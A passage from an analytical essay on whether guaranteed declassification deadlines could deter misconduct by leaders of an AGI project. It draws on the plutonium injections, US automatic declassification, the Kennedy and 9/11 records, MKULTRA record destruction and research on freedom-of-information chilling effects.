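The underlying records came out much more slowly. Scientists and contractors wanted to publish their wartime work, so in November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to draft a declassification policy. OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports* describes what followed. Tolman's committee sorted the project's research topics into those to release immediately, those whose release would benefit the country and its long-term security, and those to keep secret. It doubted that concealing scientific information could protect the nation for long. Reviewers then examined documents one at a time and had released about 500 by the end of 1946. Many scientists outside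 the project thought this insignificant, although the reviewers had also spent much of the year writing detailed guides.

Groves had also ordered an internal account, the Manhattan District History. The scientists and administrators who wrote it could include secrets because the government classified it. It ran to 35 volumes with 39 appendices or supplements. Smyth's report had reached the public within days of the bombings, but the government didn't declassify most of the fuller history until the 1960s and 1970s, at least 15 years later. The Department of Energy put the available volumes online in 2013 and 2014. Some technical details of bomb construction remained secret, because US law allows nuclear weapons information, known as Restricted Data, to stay classified indefinitely.

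Even the fuller version was an official history written by the project's own staff. A supplement to its medical volume, the Manhattan District's *Medical Program*, lists sections on how the project determined the toxicity of uranium, thorium and plutonium. Investigators later needed letters, laboratory reports and hospital charts to find out what doctors had done to particular patients.

### Plutonium injections and the 1947 memorandum

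On 10 April 1945, doctors at Oak Ridge injected a hospital patient with plutonium, four days after Smyth wrote to Oppenheimer about cuts to his draft. Over the next 27 months, doctors there and in Rochester, Chicago and San Francisco injected 18 people. They wanted to know how quickly the body gets rid of plutonium, so that they could estimate from a worker's urine how much he had absorbed. With one possible exception, they did not tell the patients what they were injecting. Oppenheimer had endorsed the Los Alamos doctors' proposal for such an experiment in late March, after receiving Smyth's first draft. He knew then that a public report was coming, but he could hardly have expected it to cover the experiment.

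The AEC took over the project's work in January 1947. On 17 April, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC sent H. A. Fidler at Oak Ridge a memorandum headed "Medical Experiments on Humans", which the blogger Valtin (2012) has transcribed. Haywood wanted the AEC to release no document that referred to such experiments and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". He did not mention any risk of helping an enemy in that instruction. The notes in the Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments* give the memorandum's official reference, and an index at the National Security Archive lists Haywood's letter among papers that a presidential committee received almost 50 years later.

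Officials were already removing medical research from the public record. In March 1947 a declassification officer reclassified two chapters of a book on the toxicology of uranium compounds. The book was to be part of the public history of the project's research, whose readers would have had no way to know about the chapters.

The AEC was also trying to set better rules. In April 1947 its general manager, Carroll Wilson, wrote that experiments on patients must offer some expectation of a therapeutic effect, and that at least two doctors must certify the patient's willingness. The same correspondence set conditions for declassifying earlier secret experiments. The committee's account, which the Department of Energy also publishes, suggests that the plutonium injections were so embarrassing because they did not meet the standards the AEC had now adopted.

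Doctors in San Francisco gave the last injection in July 1947, three months after Wilson's letter. A note in the patient's chart records that he agreed to an experimental procedure. The letter may have prompted this note, in which case a requirement to keep a written record had some effect even though it was secret. But the injection had no therapeutic purpose, so it still broke the letter's other condition, and patients could not insist on rules they did not know about. The Defense Department repeated this problem in 1953, when Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson, a different Wilson, issued protections for human subjects in the *Wilson Memorandum*, which was top secret until the government declassified it in 1975.

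A Los Alamos report on the injections became the basis for plutonium safety procedures in many places, but the public could not see it until 1971. That year the AEC downgraded it to "Official Use Only" at the urging of Patricia Durbin, a scientist who studied the effects of plutonium. Officials could then disclose the report on request but were unlikely to volunteer it. In 1973 researchers examined some of the surviving patients, still without telling them about the plutonium.

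### What disclosure brought

The experiments finally came to wide attention in November 1993, when Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the *Albuquerque Tribune*, published the names and histories of several of the people whom official papers had identified only by codes. President Clinton created the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments in January 1994. Ruth Faden, an ethicist at Johns Hopkins University, chaired it, and its members included lawyers as well as doctors, according to its *Interim Report* (1994). Her letter opening the committee's *Final Report* describes an inquiry into government-sponsored experiments and deliberate releases of radiation between 1944 and 1974. More than 200 members of the public testified.

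The committee found that the government had kept the plutonium injections secret because it feared embarrassment and lawsuits, as well as for reasons of national security. It recommended a personal apology and compensation where such secrecy had denied people the chance to seek redress. Clinton apologised on behalf of the government in October 1995, by which time all 18 plutonium patients had died. In November 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million, or about $400,000 each, to settle claims over the injection of 12 people with plutonium or uranium, only one of whom was still alive.

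Institutions lost some reputation and had to review their procedures. On the day he apologised, Clinton ordered federal agencies to re-examine how they protected research subjects and created a national commission on bioethics. But the AEC had closed in 1975, so its successors answered for its conduct.

The people responsible suffered very little, and no one was prosecuted. Joseph Hamilton, who led the work in California, had died in 1957, and Wright Langham, who analysed the results at Los Alamos, had died in 1972. About 48 years passed between the first injection and Welsome's articles. At the yearly factor of 0.875 used earlier, a penalty that far off counts for less than 0.2% of an immediate one, even if exposure is certain. These men might have cared more about their place in history, but they probably expected later generations to thank them for protecting plutonium workers.

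Earlier release would have helped some of the patients. A 25-year rule without exemptions would have opened the Oak Ridge papers of 1945 at the end of 1970 and Haywood's memorandum at the end of 1972. At least three of the patients were still alive then and could have learned what had happened to them, consulted their own doctors and sued. A five-year rule would have opened the records while more of them were alive. Even if a release rule deters nobody, it can help the people a project harms if the records open within their lifetimes.

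It is much harder to judge whether such a rule would have prevented the injections. Haywood's memorandum is some evidence that it might have, since officials who hide documents from the public and the courts must expect disclosure to harm them in some way. But he was trying to protect an institution from exposure in the near future. The doctors who gave the injections had acted earlier, in wartime, and for a purpose they thought important. Had they known that their files would open in 1970, they might have asked for consent, abandoned the experiment, or gone ahead and written down less.

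Historians cannot tell which from this history, because no similar wartime laboratory worked under a guaranteed release date. The sample is also one-sided, because they can find experiments that doctors carried out and officials concealed, but an experiment dropped for fear of later exposure would probably leave no file.

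## How automatic declassification has worked in the United States

In *Executive Order 12958* (1995), President Clinton promised that the US government would open its secrets on a fixed date, and a later version of the order still applies. No such promise had covered the files of the doctors who injected patients with plutonium. Nobody seems to have measured whether the order changed officials' conduct, as researchers did at the Fed. But a leader deciding how much to fear a release rule would first want to know whether the government keeps such a promise, and there are now thirty years of evidence on that.

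### The rule and its exemptions

Before 1995, most classified records stayed secret until someone decided to declassify them. The Department of Justice noted in its summary of President Clinton's 1995 order that the previous order did not provide for automatic declassification. The new order introduced it for records of permanent historical value more than 25 years old, and gave agencies five years to deal with those already past that age.

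President Obama's Executive Order 13526 replaced the previous order in 2009 and kept its 25-year rule. Under the order, as published on GovInfo, an agency head can exempt specific information on nine grounds: intelligence sources and methods; help in making weapons of mass destruction; code systems; advanced weapons technology; war plans still in force; serious harm to foreign relations; protection of the president; current emergency plans and security weaknesses; and anything that a statute or treaty keeps secret.

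The agency must propose each exemption to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel at least a year before the information is due for automatic declassification. Most of the panel's members are senior officials from departments that classify information, such as State and Defense, though one comes from the National Archives. If the panel rejects a proposal, the agency head may appeal to the president, and the information stays classified until the president decides. An agency can also propose to exempt a whole series of files if their contents "almost invariably" qualify for exemption.

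Exempt records reach a second limit at 50 years. After that, agencies can still withhold the identities of human sources, the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction and, in extraordinary cases, other specific information. A third limit applies at 75 years unless the panel approves a further extension. The White House's *21st Century Government* announced that the order established for the first time the principle that no records may remain classified indefinitely. Each extension needs its own end date or event, but the order sets no maximum after 75 years.

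### One memo's route to the reading room

Suppose a Defense Department official wrote a memo in March 2001 about a foreign missile programme, quoting a CIA report and a State Department cable. On a simple reading of the rule, anyone could read the memo starting in January 2027.

The rule applies only if the National Archives has judged the memo worth keeping permanently. *Can We Finally See Those Records?* (David, 2013) estimates that only about 8% of classified records have this status. The memo may also be released more than 25 years after it was written, because the order lets an agency treat related records made up to ten years apart as one block, which opens 25 years after its newest record. If the memo belongs to a block that runs to 2008, it is not due for release until the end of 2033. Release can be delayed by up to five more years for a copy on microfilm or another awkward medium,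 and by three for an overlooked file.

The order allows secrecy to lapse without a review, but agencies were unwilling to let that happen, and David found that almost none of them declassified even old, unimportant records in bulk. So a Defense Department reviewer reads the memo. The Kyl-Lott amendment, a 1998 law, also requires a specially trained reviewer to check every page for nuclear weapons secrets, unless the department has certified that files of that kind are highly unlikely to contain any. Agencies seem to have certified very few.

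Normally, only the agency that produced information can declassify it, so the Defense Department cannot release the CIA's or the State Department's information, and the memo goes to both agencies for review. The National Declassification Center, which Obama's order created within the National Archives, manages these referrals for records the Archives already holds. An agency that doesn't answer the centre within a year can no longer keep its information in the record classified. If the referral comes from another agency's review facility, the limit is three years. This is one of the better parts of the order, because an agency cannot keep a record secret by ignoring the referral.

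Suppose the State Department clears its cable, but the CIA finds that one sentence would still identify a source. In 2013, every agency except the CIA reviewed these records on a pass-fail basis, which is faster than redaction but withholds an entire document because of a single word. The reader would see none of the document, not even the Defense Department's own conclusions.

She could then request the memo under freedom of information law, or through a procedure called mandatory declassification review, and the department would have to consider releasing it in part. But she would need to describe the memo well enough for officials to find it, and if its existence were classified, the department could refuse to confirm it. If the department turned her down, she could appeal within the department, and a mandatory review request could then go to the appeals panel. These routes are getting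 slower. OGIS, the federal ombudsman for information requests, reports in *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) that full-time staff handling freedom of information requests at 25 departments and agencies fell by 16% in a year, while backlogs grew by 27%.

Even if every agency clears the memo, it may still be in a Defense Department file. The Secretary of Defense's office keeps its senior officials' papers for 40 years before they become eligible for transfer to the National Archives, so a memo from one of those officials would not reach the reading room before 2041 unless the department sent it earlier.

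### Missed deadlines

The first deadline was April 2000, for records made before 1975. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the government, estimated that more than 1.5 billion pages were due. Many agencies took several years just to set up a review programme.

In November 1999, five months before the deadline, Clinton postponed it to October 2001 for records that concerned a single agency, and to April 2003 for those that concerned several agencies or intelligence sources. In March 2003, a month before the later date, President Bush issued an order that moved the deadline to the end of 2006. The office's *Revisions to Executive Order 12958 on Classified National Security Information* described the order's main purpose as giving agencies more time to work through the backlog.

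After years of extensions, the deadline of 31 December 2006 held for at least part of the backlog. A *New York Times* report from that month, reproduced in Dayton Codebreakers' *The Story Declassified, 1995*, predicted that hundreds of millions of pages would lose their classification at midnight on New Year's Eve. Bush's order had allowed three more years, until 31 December 2009, for records that several agencies had to review. On 29 December 2009, Obama signed an order that replaced that date with a limit of up to three years from when an agency received the referral.

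Some records from before 1975 thus had their release date moved three times in ten years, each time within months or days of the date. The rule has lasted 31 years, so the 3% yearly chance of repeal assumed in the deterrence condition may be too high. But the condition leaves out postponement, which presidents have found much easier than repeal. A leader who expects an extension whenever a deadline approaches will discount the penalty over a longer delay than the official one.

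Obama also gave the new centre until the end of 2013 to clear a backlog that officials estimated at 400 million pages. The centre recounted and found 361 million. After three of its four years, it had fully processed almost 94 million pages and released 57 million. It said publicly that it would probably miss the deadline, mainly because of the page-by-page search for nuclear secrets.

### How much came out

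David reports that between 1995 and 2011, agencies declassified about 1.3 billion of the roughly 2.5 billion pages that came under the rule. He doubts the 1.3 billion figure because several agencies may each have counted the same document, and some counts probably included pages that were never classified. The figures for individual agencies have the same weaknesses, but the differences between them are too large to be accounting errors alone.

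| Agency | Pages reviewed | Pages declassified | Share declassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | 102 million | 86 million | 84% |
| National Security Agency (to 2006) | 48 million | 38 million | 79% |
| Army | 295 million | 188 million | 64% |
| Navy | 592 million | 371 million | 63% |
| Air Force | 108 million | 44 million | 41% |
| CIA | 170 million | 37 million | 22% |
| Department of Justice | 100 million | 20 million | 20% |
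| Department of Energy | 15 million | 1 million | 7% |
| National Reconnaissance Office (to 2006) | 1.5 million | 71,000 | 5% |

The State Department released most of the records it reviewed. The Department of Energy, which designs nuclear weapons, and the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds spy satellites, released the smallest shares. An AGI project would probably have more in common with these two agencies than with the State Department. But technical work does not always lead to a low share, since the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications and breaks codes, released a surprisingly large share of its records.

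These shares leave out files that agencies never had to review. In 1998 the White House exempted 94.5 million pages of CIA files, or 60% of the agency's records under the rule, most of them probably for 50 years. The FBI had obtained an even broader exemption in October 1995, when its director and the head of the Information Security Oversight Office signed an agreement permanently exempting all of its records, on the grounds that releasing them would almost always violate privacy law. Eleven years later, after a preliminary review of its older files, the FBI said it no longer needed the blanket exemption. Because the exemption had removed the deadline for reviewing the files, nobody had tested the privacy claim in the meantime.

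### Declassified, but not on the shelf

Declassification allows officials to show a page to the public, but the page still has to reach a place where people can read it, and someone may have to remove private information first. The oversight office reported that 460 million of the pages declassified between 1995 and 2006 had become available, a figure David thinks is too high. Adding the centre's 57 million gives about 520 million, or two-fifths of all the pages that agencies claimed to have declassified by 2011.

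Most of these were low-level records, some dating back to the Second World War. Few of the files of Secretaries of Defense from the late 1950s to the early 1970s had completed the process, although many were more than 40 years old. The backlog also contained 4.5 million pages that drew on closely held intelligence, and the centre found it could declassify none of them. This matters more than the total for a leader tempted by misconduct, because his own papers would be among the most sensitive and would concern the most agencies, so they would probably come out last.

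Storage rules cause further delay. The CIA and the National Security Agency keep all their records for 50 years before they become eligible for transfer to the National Archives, and the FBI does the same with many of its own. The National Archives cannot force an agency to hand over files, even when they are due under the agency's own schedule. In 2007, archivists at the Reagan presidential library estimated that they would need a hundred years to process everything for release with their existing resources.

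Agencies can also withdraw records after releasing them. In late 2005 the historian Matthew Aid discovered that papers he had copied at the National Archives years earlier had disappeared from the open shelves. The CIA, the Air Force and other agencies had been removing records since the late 1990s, under agreements with the National Archives that kept some of their roles secret. In an April 2006 audit, the oversight office counted more than 25,000 withdrawn records. It judged that nearly two-thirds of a sample contained information that should have stayed classified, but that about a quarter clearly did not. An AGI project could make such withdrawals much harder by publishing its records online, where anyone could keep a copy.

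Few people work mainly on declassification. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), agencies reported the equivalent of 1,384 full-time staff whose main duty was declassification. Of these, 390 worked on automatic declassification, which was supposed to run by itself, and 539 on freedom of information requests, which are answered one at a time.

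Nobody knows with any confidence what the whole classification system costs. The office collects spending figures every year but finds them too erratic to support firm conclusions. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. The office cannot tell whether their spending or their accounting changed.

Its inspectors also found errors made when documents were first classified. Of 161 classified documents they examined in 2024, 34% contained errors, including some that set the wrong period of secrecy. One of nine classification guides, which tell staff what to classify and for how long, did not properly specify when secrecy should end. A release rule depends on someone entering the right date when the record is made, which busy people do badly even when the law requires it.

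### What an AGI project could keep outside the rule

A private company's board minutes have no release date under the order, because it covers only information that the government owns, controls or has commissioned. A contractor's records come under the order only if the contract puts them under an agency's control. In the opening case, company leaders who let a model automate their research could keep the minutes secret for ever. If the government classified the project, some of the project's records might acquire a release date. But declassification would not remove legal protection for trade secrets, so the company might still be able to keep those records closed.

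The order also excludes Restricted Data, the nuclear weapons information that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allows to stay secret indefinitely. It likewise excludes the confusingly named Formerly Restricted Data, which covers the military use of those weapons, including how many there were and where they were stored. Because neither category has a deadline for release, officials have little reason to ask whether the secrecy still serves a purpose. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which Congress created in 2000 to advise the president, found in 2012 that Formerly Restricted Data was often obsolete and of great interest to historians, but extremely difficult to get declassified.

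This exclusion slows the release of other records too. Any page might mention a nuclear secret, so reviewers have to search files that contain none. By the end of 2012, about half of the 265 million pages left in the centre's backlog still needed this search, review by other agencies, or both. If Congress made dangerous AI methods secret by statute in the same way, reviewers might have to check every email and set of minutes from an AGI project for those methods, which would delay the release of harmless records.

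Automatic declassification would have a different weakness for a government-run project, because a president can change an executive order without Congress's approval. Obama's order creates no right enforceable in court against the government, and officials need to carry it out only as far as funds allow. A president who had secretly approved a reckless training run could postpone release of the records showing it. The president would have to do so publicly, but extensions for an overworked archive seldom attract much attention.

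### A deadline set by Congress

Congress took a firmer approach to the records of President Kennedy's assassination. A law of October 1992 required their full release within 25 years, by 26 October 2017. After that date only the president could keep a record closed, and only by certifying that its release would cause identifiable harm that outweighed the public interest. The law also set up a temporary board of private citizens, which could order release over an agency's objections, although the president could overrule it on records from the executive branch. The board reviewed the collection in the 1990s, and by the deadline the National Archives had opened the great majority of it in full.

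The remaining records came out slowly. On deadline day, President Trump approved the release of about 2,800 records but gave agencies six more months to review the rest. In April 2018 he postponed many of those until October 2021. President Biden allowed further delays, the first partly because of the pandemic. He released more than 13,000 documents in December 2022, and in 2023 he left what was still withheld to agency plans that tied release to future events. Trump ordered full release in January 2025, and the National Archives put tens of thousands of pages online that March. The Freedom of the Press Foundation (2025), which campaigns for open government, notes that the public waited more than 60 years.

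Some of these records came out more than seven years after the statute's deadline. The first deadline under Clinton's order slipped by almost as much, from April 2000 to the end of 2006. The statute still achieved more than the order, because its late records were a small remainder that the citizens' board had already examined, whereas agencies had not finished reviewing the older records when the order's deadline moved. The two presidents also had to take public responsibility for each delay, but neither suffered much for it, even though the subject interested millions of people. A statute prevents one person from repealing a release date, but much of that protection is lost if the statute lets the same person grant exceptions.

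### The September 11 records

Classified records from 2001, including those on the September 11 attacks, are due for automatic declassification on 31 December 2026. They are a good test of the rule because public interest in them is very high and officials have had 25 years to prepare.

The Public Interest Declassification Board has long doubted that the deadline would be enough. In 2008 it recommended the early release of historically important 9/11 Commission records, according to its *Backlogs, Bottlenecks, and Delay* (2025). The commission investigated the attacks from 2002 to 2004 and gathered nearly 570 cubic feet of records. The Freedom of the Press Foundation reports that a large share remained classified in 2025. The Board's *PIDB Calls for the Review and Release of All 9/11 Records* (2026) describes a public meeting in January 2026 at which members called for a government-wide review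 of the records and said agencies should have to justify any continued secrecy.

Ezra Cohen, one of the Board's vice chairs, compared the prospects with those of the Kennedy files and warned that the government was "on track for this to be just as delayed, if not more delayed", according to ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances. The same report quotes an official named Thomas on the scale of the problem. The records came from the executive branch, the legislature and private bodies, and different legal standards governed each. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the Board blamed the delay on weaknesses throughout the system and asked for more modern methods and adequate resources. Its members had watched agencies demonstrate and test automated tools, including some that use AI to help review documents.

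The December deadline also covers less than publicized, because it applies to records made in 2001. The commission's own papers date from 2002 to 2004, so if the order's ordinary calculation applies to them, they are due for declassification between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029. The order also permits an agency to keep its files from the Bush administration as a single block. If it does, its papers from 2001 are not due until the end of 2034, 25 years after the last records in the block. Agencies that wanted exemptions for ordinary records from 2001 had to propose them by the end of 2025.

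The most important release so far came before the deadline. It was the commission's 7,000-word summary of what the president's daily intelligence briefings had said about al-Qaeda and related subjects in the three years before the attacks. *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026), which the Board published on 1 September, explains that the Board asked for the summary because reviewing all the underlying briefings would mean examining a large volume of highly sensitive records at several agencies. The Board had also asked for records of interviews with five senior officials, but these were still awaiting release.

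The summary and those five interviews came out ten days later, on the 25th anniversary of the attacks. The CIA also released dozens of the briefings themselves. Its director called this "an act of exceptional transparency" and the agency's largest single release of such documents, according to the Associated Press' *CIA releases dozens of presidential daily briefs on bin Laden and al-Qaida* (2026).

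The Board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026) describes how this happened. The Board appealed to the panel for the summary in 2022. In June 2026 it wrote to President Trump, and the National Security Council then directed the panel to review the records. Agency staff went through them line by line. The review had made little visible progress for four years, but it finished within about ten weeks of the letter. For these records, at least, the main obstacle seems to have been that nobody powerful had made them a priority. The approaching anniversary also helped, but the automatic rule did not release the records.

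On 14 September the Attorney General, Todd Blanche, promised to release more 9/11 records but gave no timetable, according to CBS News' *Blanche vows to release more 9/11 documents* (2026). Relatives of the victims had accused successive governments of hiding evidence about Saudi Arabia. Blanche denied that the government was protecting anyone and said it withheld only genuinely classified information. Readers cannot check that claim while the records stay closed. Two days later the Board met to discuss its next steps and its priorities for 2027, according to its *PIDB Executive Session held on September 16, 2026* (2026).

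When the deadline passes, many other records from 2001 will probably lose their classification without an announcement. Most will still be in agency storage. Historians can judge the result only by requesting particular files and learning which ones the agencies exempted.

### An expiry date without review

Almost every delay described here begins with someone reviewing a page to decide whether it is safe to release. Aftergood (2021), in *A “Drop Dead” Date for Classified Info*, proposes eliminating that review. A document's classification would lapse at a fixed age, with no referrals or exemptions.

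Steven Garfinkel, who then ran the Information Security Oversight Office, said in 1996 that the first draft of Clinton's executive order had set an absolute limit of 40 years on classification. He thought this was safe because his reviewers ended up declassifying far more than 99% of material that old. Campaigners for openness, including Aftergood, objected that 40 years was too long. They won a limit of 25 years, but it came with nine exemptions, and agencies then had to search their files for anything exempt. The shorter deadline may have delayed the release of some records that the 40-year limit would have opened without argument. Under the original draft, everything from before 1986 would now be open, except for categories that an executive order cannot declassify.

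The security objection is that even a small share of a very large archive can do serious harm. If 0.5% of the centre's 361 million pages were still sensitive, that would be about 1.8 million pages, and nobody could remove them without reading the rest. This happened on a smaller scale in the 1990s, when reviewers failed to recognise some nuclear weapons information and declassified it. Congress responded by requiring page-by-page checks, which later slowed the declassification of other records. A single damaging release under an automatic limit might provoke a similar reaction.

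Aftergood accepts part of this. His limit would not apply to nuclear information protected by statute or to secrets the government must keep under a treaty, and he would allow a rare exception for an old document that posed a threat someone could explain. He also argues that foreign governments have broken into so many US information systems that releasing half-century-old papers would add little risk. That argument is fair for rival states, which may already have the papers, but weaker for terrorists and criminals, who probably do not. His exemption for nuclear secrets would also still require some of the review he wants to avoid, unless officials had filed those secrets separately from the start.

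Garfinkel's figure comes from ordinary government files after 40 years, by which time most sources have died and most weapons are obsolete. An AGI project that wanted its rule to influence living leaders would need a much earlier date. An absolute limit of five years might be safe for board minutes with no technical detail, but it would be reckless for files that might explain how to build a pathogen. Nobody has figures on how often the two kinds of information appear on the same page.

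## Records that were destroyed or never made

Records can be released on a set date only if they still exist. In January 1973 Sidney Gottlieb, the retiring head of the CIA's technical service, ordered the files of MKULTRA destroyed, a programme that had drugged people without their knowledge. An internal CIA inquiry in 1975 found that the destruction covered both the branch's own files and others that staff had retrieved from the archives. The inquiry concluded that Richard Helms, the agency's director, who was about to leave office, may have told Gottlieb to destroy the files.

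Leaders who expect publication could destroy their records or avoid writing anything down. Either would lower the chance of exposure (p in the deterrence condition), and historians would lose papers they might have had without a release rule.

### What survived of MKULTRA

MKULTRA ran from 1953 to 1964 and paid for research on drugs, hypnosis and other ways of influencing behaviour. When Senate investigators asked about it in 1975, the CIA could give them little beyond a 1963 report by its inspector general and some payment records. Almost everyone who had worked on the parts that interested the investigators had left. Two years later the CIA's new director, Stansfield Turner, told the Senate that the agency had found seven more boxes of records (Turner, 1977, *Statement of Admiral Stansfield Turner Director of Central Intelligence*).

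The boxes survived because they weren't filed in the usual place. The branch usually kept the financial papers of sensitive projects in the project files, but in 1970, for unknown reasons, its budget section sent these to a records centre with its own old accounts. As a result, the CIA missed them when it tried to destroy them in 1973 and again when it searched for them on the Senate's behalf in 1975. An employee answering freedom of information requests eventually found them by checking every list of the branch's stored papers.

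Most of the papers were vouchers, accounts and payment approvals, but investigators could still use them to identify 149 subprojects, 185 outside researchers and 80 institutions, including 44 colleges or universities and three prisons. At least six subprojects had tested drugs on people without their knowledge. Investigators also learned that three people, rather than the one they already knew of, had been involved in tests at safe houses in New York and San Francisco.

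The boxes contained almost nothing about results and no names of the people whom researchers had drugged without their knowledge. The CIA could only look for clues to who those people were.

Turner attributed only some of this to the destruction. According to the 1963 report, the practice was "to maintain no records of the planning and approval of test programs", so even complete files would have had gaps. Researchers later filled some of the gaps from testimony, including Gottlieb's 1983 deposition in a lawsuit over experiments at a Montreal hospital. The National Security Archive has published the deposition.

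Automatic declassification began only in 1995, so neither Gottlieb nor Helms faced a release date when they destroyed the MKULTRA records. The case therefore shows that the people who run a secret programme can destroy its records, but not that a promise of publication makes them more likely to do so. Researchers would have to test that by comparing how officials write when they expect their records to be released and when they don't.

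### What access laws did to written records

Freedom of information laws provide such a comparison, because officials subject to them know that outsiders may read what they write. Critics of these laws predict a chilling effect, in which officials give blander advice or stop recording it. Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover looked for this effect in Britain, where the law took effect in 2005. According to University College London's *Evaluating Freedom of Information*, Hazell's research unit interviewed 56 officials in eight government departments, 90 officials and others across 16 local authorities, and 30 MPs, peers and parliamentary officials. The researchers examined whether advice had become less frank, whether the official record had deteriorated, and whether government was receiving less information.

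They found little hard evidence of any of these. When officials had failed to record or share something, they usually had another reason, such as fear of leaks. Worthy and Hazell's *Disruptive, dynamic and democratic?* (2017) looked back over ten years of the law and again concluded that it had not significantly changed how government works. According to *Disruptive or beneficial?*, Democratic Audit's summary of the same research, records had certainly got worse, but because of email and mobile phones.

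The Independent Commission on Freedom of Information's *Note of meeting between Lord Burns and Professor Hazell* (2015) records Hazell as saying that ministers strongly believed in a chilling effect. Officials took a more balanced view, because they knew any particular piece of advice was unlikely to attract a request. Jack Straw, a former home secretary, told a parliamentary committee that he knew of departments holding meetings without minutes for fear of disclosure, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2012).

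The Justice Committee could not settle whether there was a chilling effect. In conclusions reproduced in the UK *Government Response to the Justice Committee's Report*, it accepted that the researchers had judged the effect "negligible to marginal". But it added that some of their interviewees had described changes in behaviour, and that hard evidence of a chilling effect would be very difficult to find if it existed.

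Nobody can count the memos that officials decided not to write. A thin file may mean that an official was hiding something, was busy, or had settled the matter by telephone as usual. Worthy (2025), in *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20*, points out that officials have not made noticeably more use of the two exemptions that protect policy discussions. This is weak evidence against a chilling effect, because the exemptions apply only to discussions that were recorded.

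The witnesses also have their own interests. Ministers who dislike answering requests gain from saying that the law damages government, and Tony Blair and David Cameron both complained about it publicly. Officials have the opposite incentive, because admitting that they avoid creating records means admitting to misconduct. The interviews may therefore understate the effect, while ministers probably exaggerate it.

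Canadian archivists avoided this problem by reading the files. *In Search of the Chill*, by Badgley, Dixon and Dozois, compares records from before and after 1983, when Canada's access law took effect. The archivists expected to find that the law had done harm. Their sample came from seven areas of government and included registration files for 24 aircraft, 23 files on public works, the minutes of two committees, and papers on prime ministers' visits to Moscow in 1971 and 1993.

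They found no harm attributable to the law. The files on the 1993 visit were as detailed as those from 1971 and slightly more numerous, although by 1993 diplomats could have used a secure telephone line to avoid writing things down. Officials had also kept embarrassing papers, such as a memo about pushing ahead with work in Banff National Park before an environmental assessment could get in the way.

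The committee minutes are less reassuring. One committee's minutes were much shorter in the 1980s and 1990s than before, and the other's were mostly shorter after 1985. Badgley and colleagues attribute this to administrative needs and the minute-takers' habits, because they found no direct evidence that the law was responsible. But people who shorten minutes to avoid scrutiny seldom write down why. These committees also resemble an AGI project's board more than an aircraft registry does.

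In May 1989 the Canadian Blood Committee, which set policy on blood products, voted unanimously to destroy the tapes and transcripts of its meetings so that nobody could obtain them under Canada's access to information law. The public learned of this because the committee had recorded the decision and the reason for it, and those records became evidence at an inquiry in 1995. The police could not establish whether the committee had acted with criminal intent.

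Badgley and colleagues call their study preliminary. The sample was small, they worked for the government whose records they were judging, and they saw only the small share of files that reach the archive. In *Access Law and Lost Records*, a commentary on the Canadian debate, Forsyth likewise found no substantial evidence that access laws discourage record-keeping, though he accepted that officials use tactics to resist requests.

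Access laws can also improve records. Shepherd, Stevenson and Flinn, in *Information governance, records management and freedom of information*, interviewed 27 people at 19 English local authorities in 2008 and 2009. Five authorities had employed a records manager before the British law, and another seven appointed one afterwards. But one officer said that her authority's rules on how long to keep files had gone out of date because of the work of handling requests. In 16 of the 22 interviews, people mentioned reorganisation and smaller offices as other reasons for changing how their authority kept its records.

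The small effect found in Britain may understate how much people at an AGI project would hold back under a release rule. An official's memo could come out within weeks under an access law but probably never will, while a release rule makes publication almost certain, though years later. Even discounted for a five-year delay, near-certain publication is a much stronger reason to hold back than a small chance that someone requests the memo.

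The Canadian evidence is a little more encouraging. Before 1983, most Canadian records already opened after 30 years, so officials' records went from likely release decades later to possible release at any time. If the prospect of being read had strongly affected what officials wrote, the change should have been visible in the files.

### Messages that disappear

The prospect of disclosure seems to discourage senior politicians from keeping records more than it discourages their officials. Worthy found that civil servants expected more trouble for lacking a record than for having one, but he sees signs that ministers have become reluctant to keep records. He cites the inquiry into a failed renewable heat scheme in Northern Ireland, which revealed that people had deliberately kept no records of some meetings to frustrate information requests. An AGI project's leaders are probably more like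 ministers than civil servants, because few people can demand to see their files.

Messaging apps have made avoidance easier. The UK's Information Commissioner reported in 2022 that ministers and staff at the health department had used private channels extensively, a practice common across government. He did not think they were trying to avoid the access law. Some deletions during the Covid pandemic are harder to excuse. Worthy quotes Vaughan Gething, a Welsh minister, telling colleagues, "I'm deleting the messages in this group. They can be captured in an FoI". That message evidently survived, as deleted messages often do when other people have also received them.

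In Britain it is a crime to destroy information to prevent its disclosure, but only after someone has requested it. The *Independent Freedom of Information Commission Report* found that prosecutors had never brought a case. Prosecutions had to start within six months of the offence, and the Information Commissioner had usually not finished investigating by then. A release rule would need a broader prohibition, because an AGI project's staff could destroy the minutes of a meeting years before anyone was entitled to ask for them.

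Technology companies can also delete messages automatically, so nobody has to decide to destroy anything. Google's internal chats typically vanished after 24 hours. When companies and consumers sued over its app store, Google left automatic deletion on and let employees choose which chats to keep, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described in *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation* (2023). The plaintiffs asked in April 2021 why they had received so few chats, and Google explained six months later.

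In a separate case about online advertising, the US government alleged that Google had trained employees to move sensitive discussions to these chats, according to Edelman (2025), in *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Ad Tech)*. Judges have also been critical. Amit Mehta, who heard the government's case about Google's search engine, wrote that he was taken aback by "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail" (quoted in Edelman, 2025, *Google Discovery Violations in The State of Texas, et. al., v. Google*).

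### How courts treat missing evidence

People involved in a US lawsuit have to preserve relevant records, including chats. If they don't, the judge may punish them or draw an adverse inference, presuming that the lost material would have hurt their case. Under federal rules, a judge may draw this inference about lost electronic records only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

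The government asked Mehta to draw this inference because Google had been deleting chats since 2008. He dealt with the request in three pages at the end of a 286-page opinion (PYMNTS, 2024). He imposed no penalty, partly because he had found enough evidence against Google without the chats (summary distributed by Publicnow, 2024).

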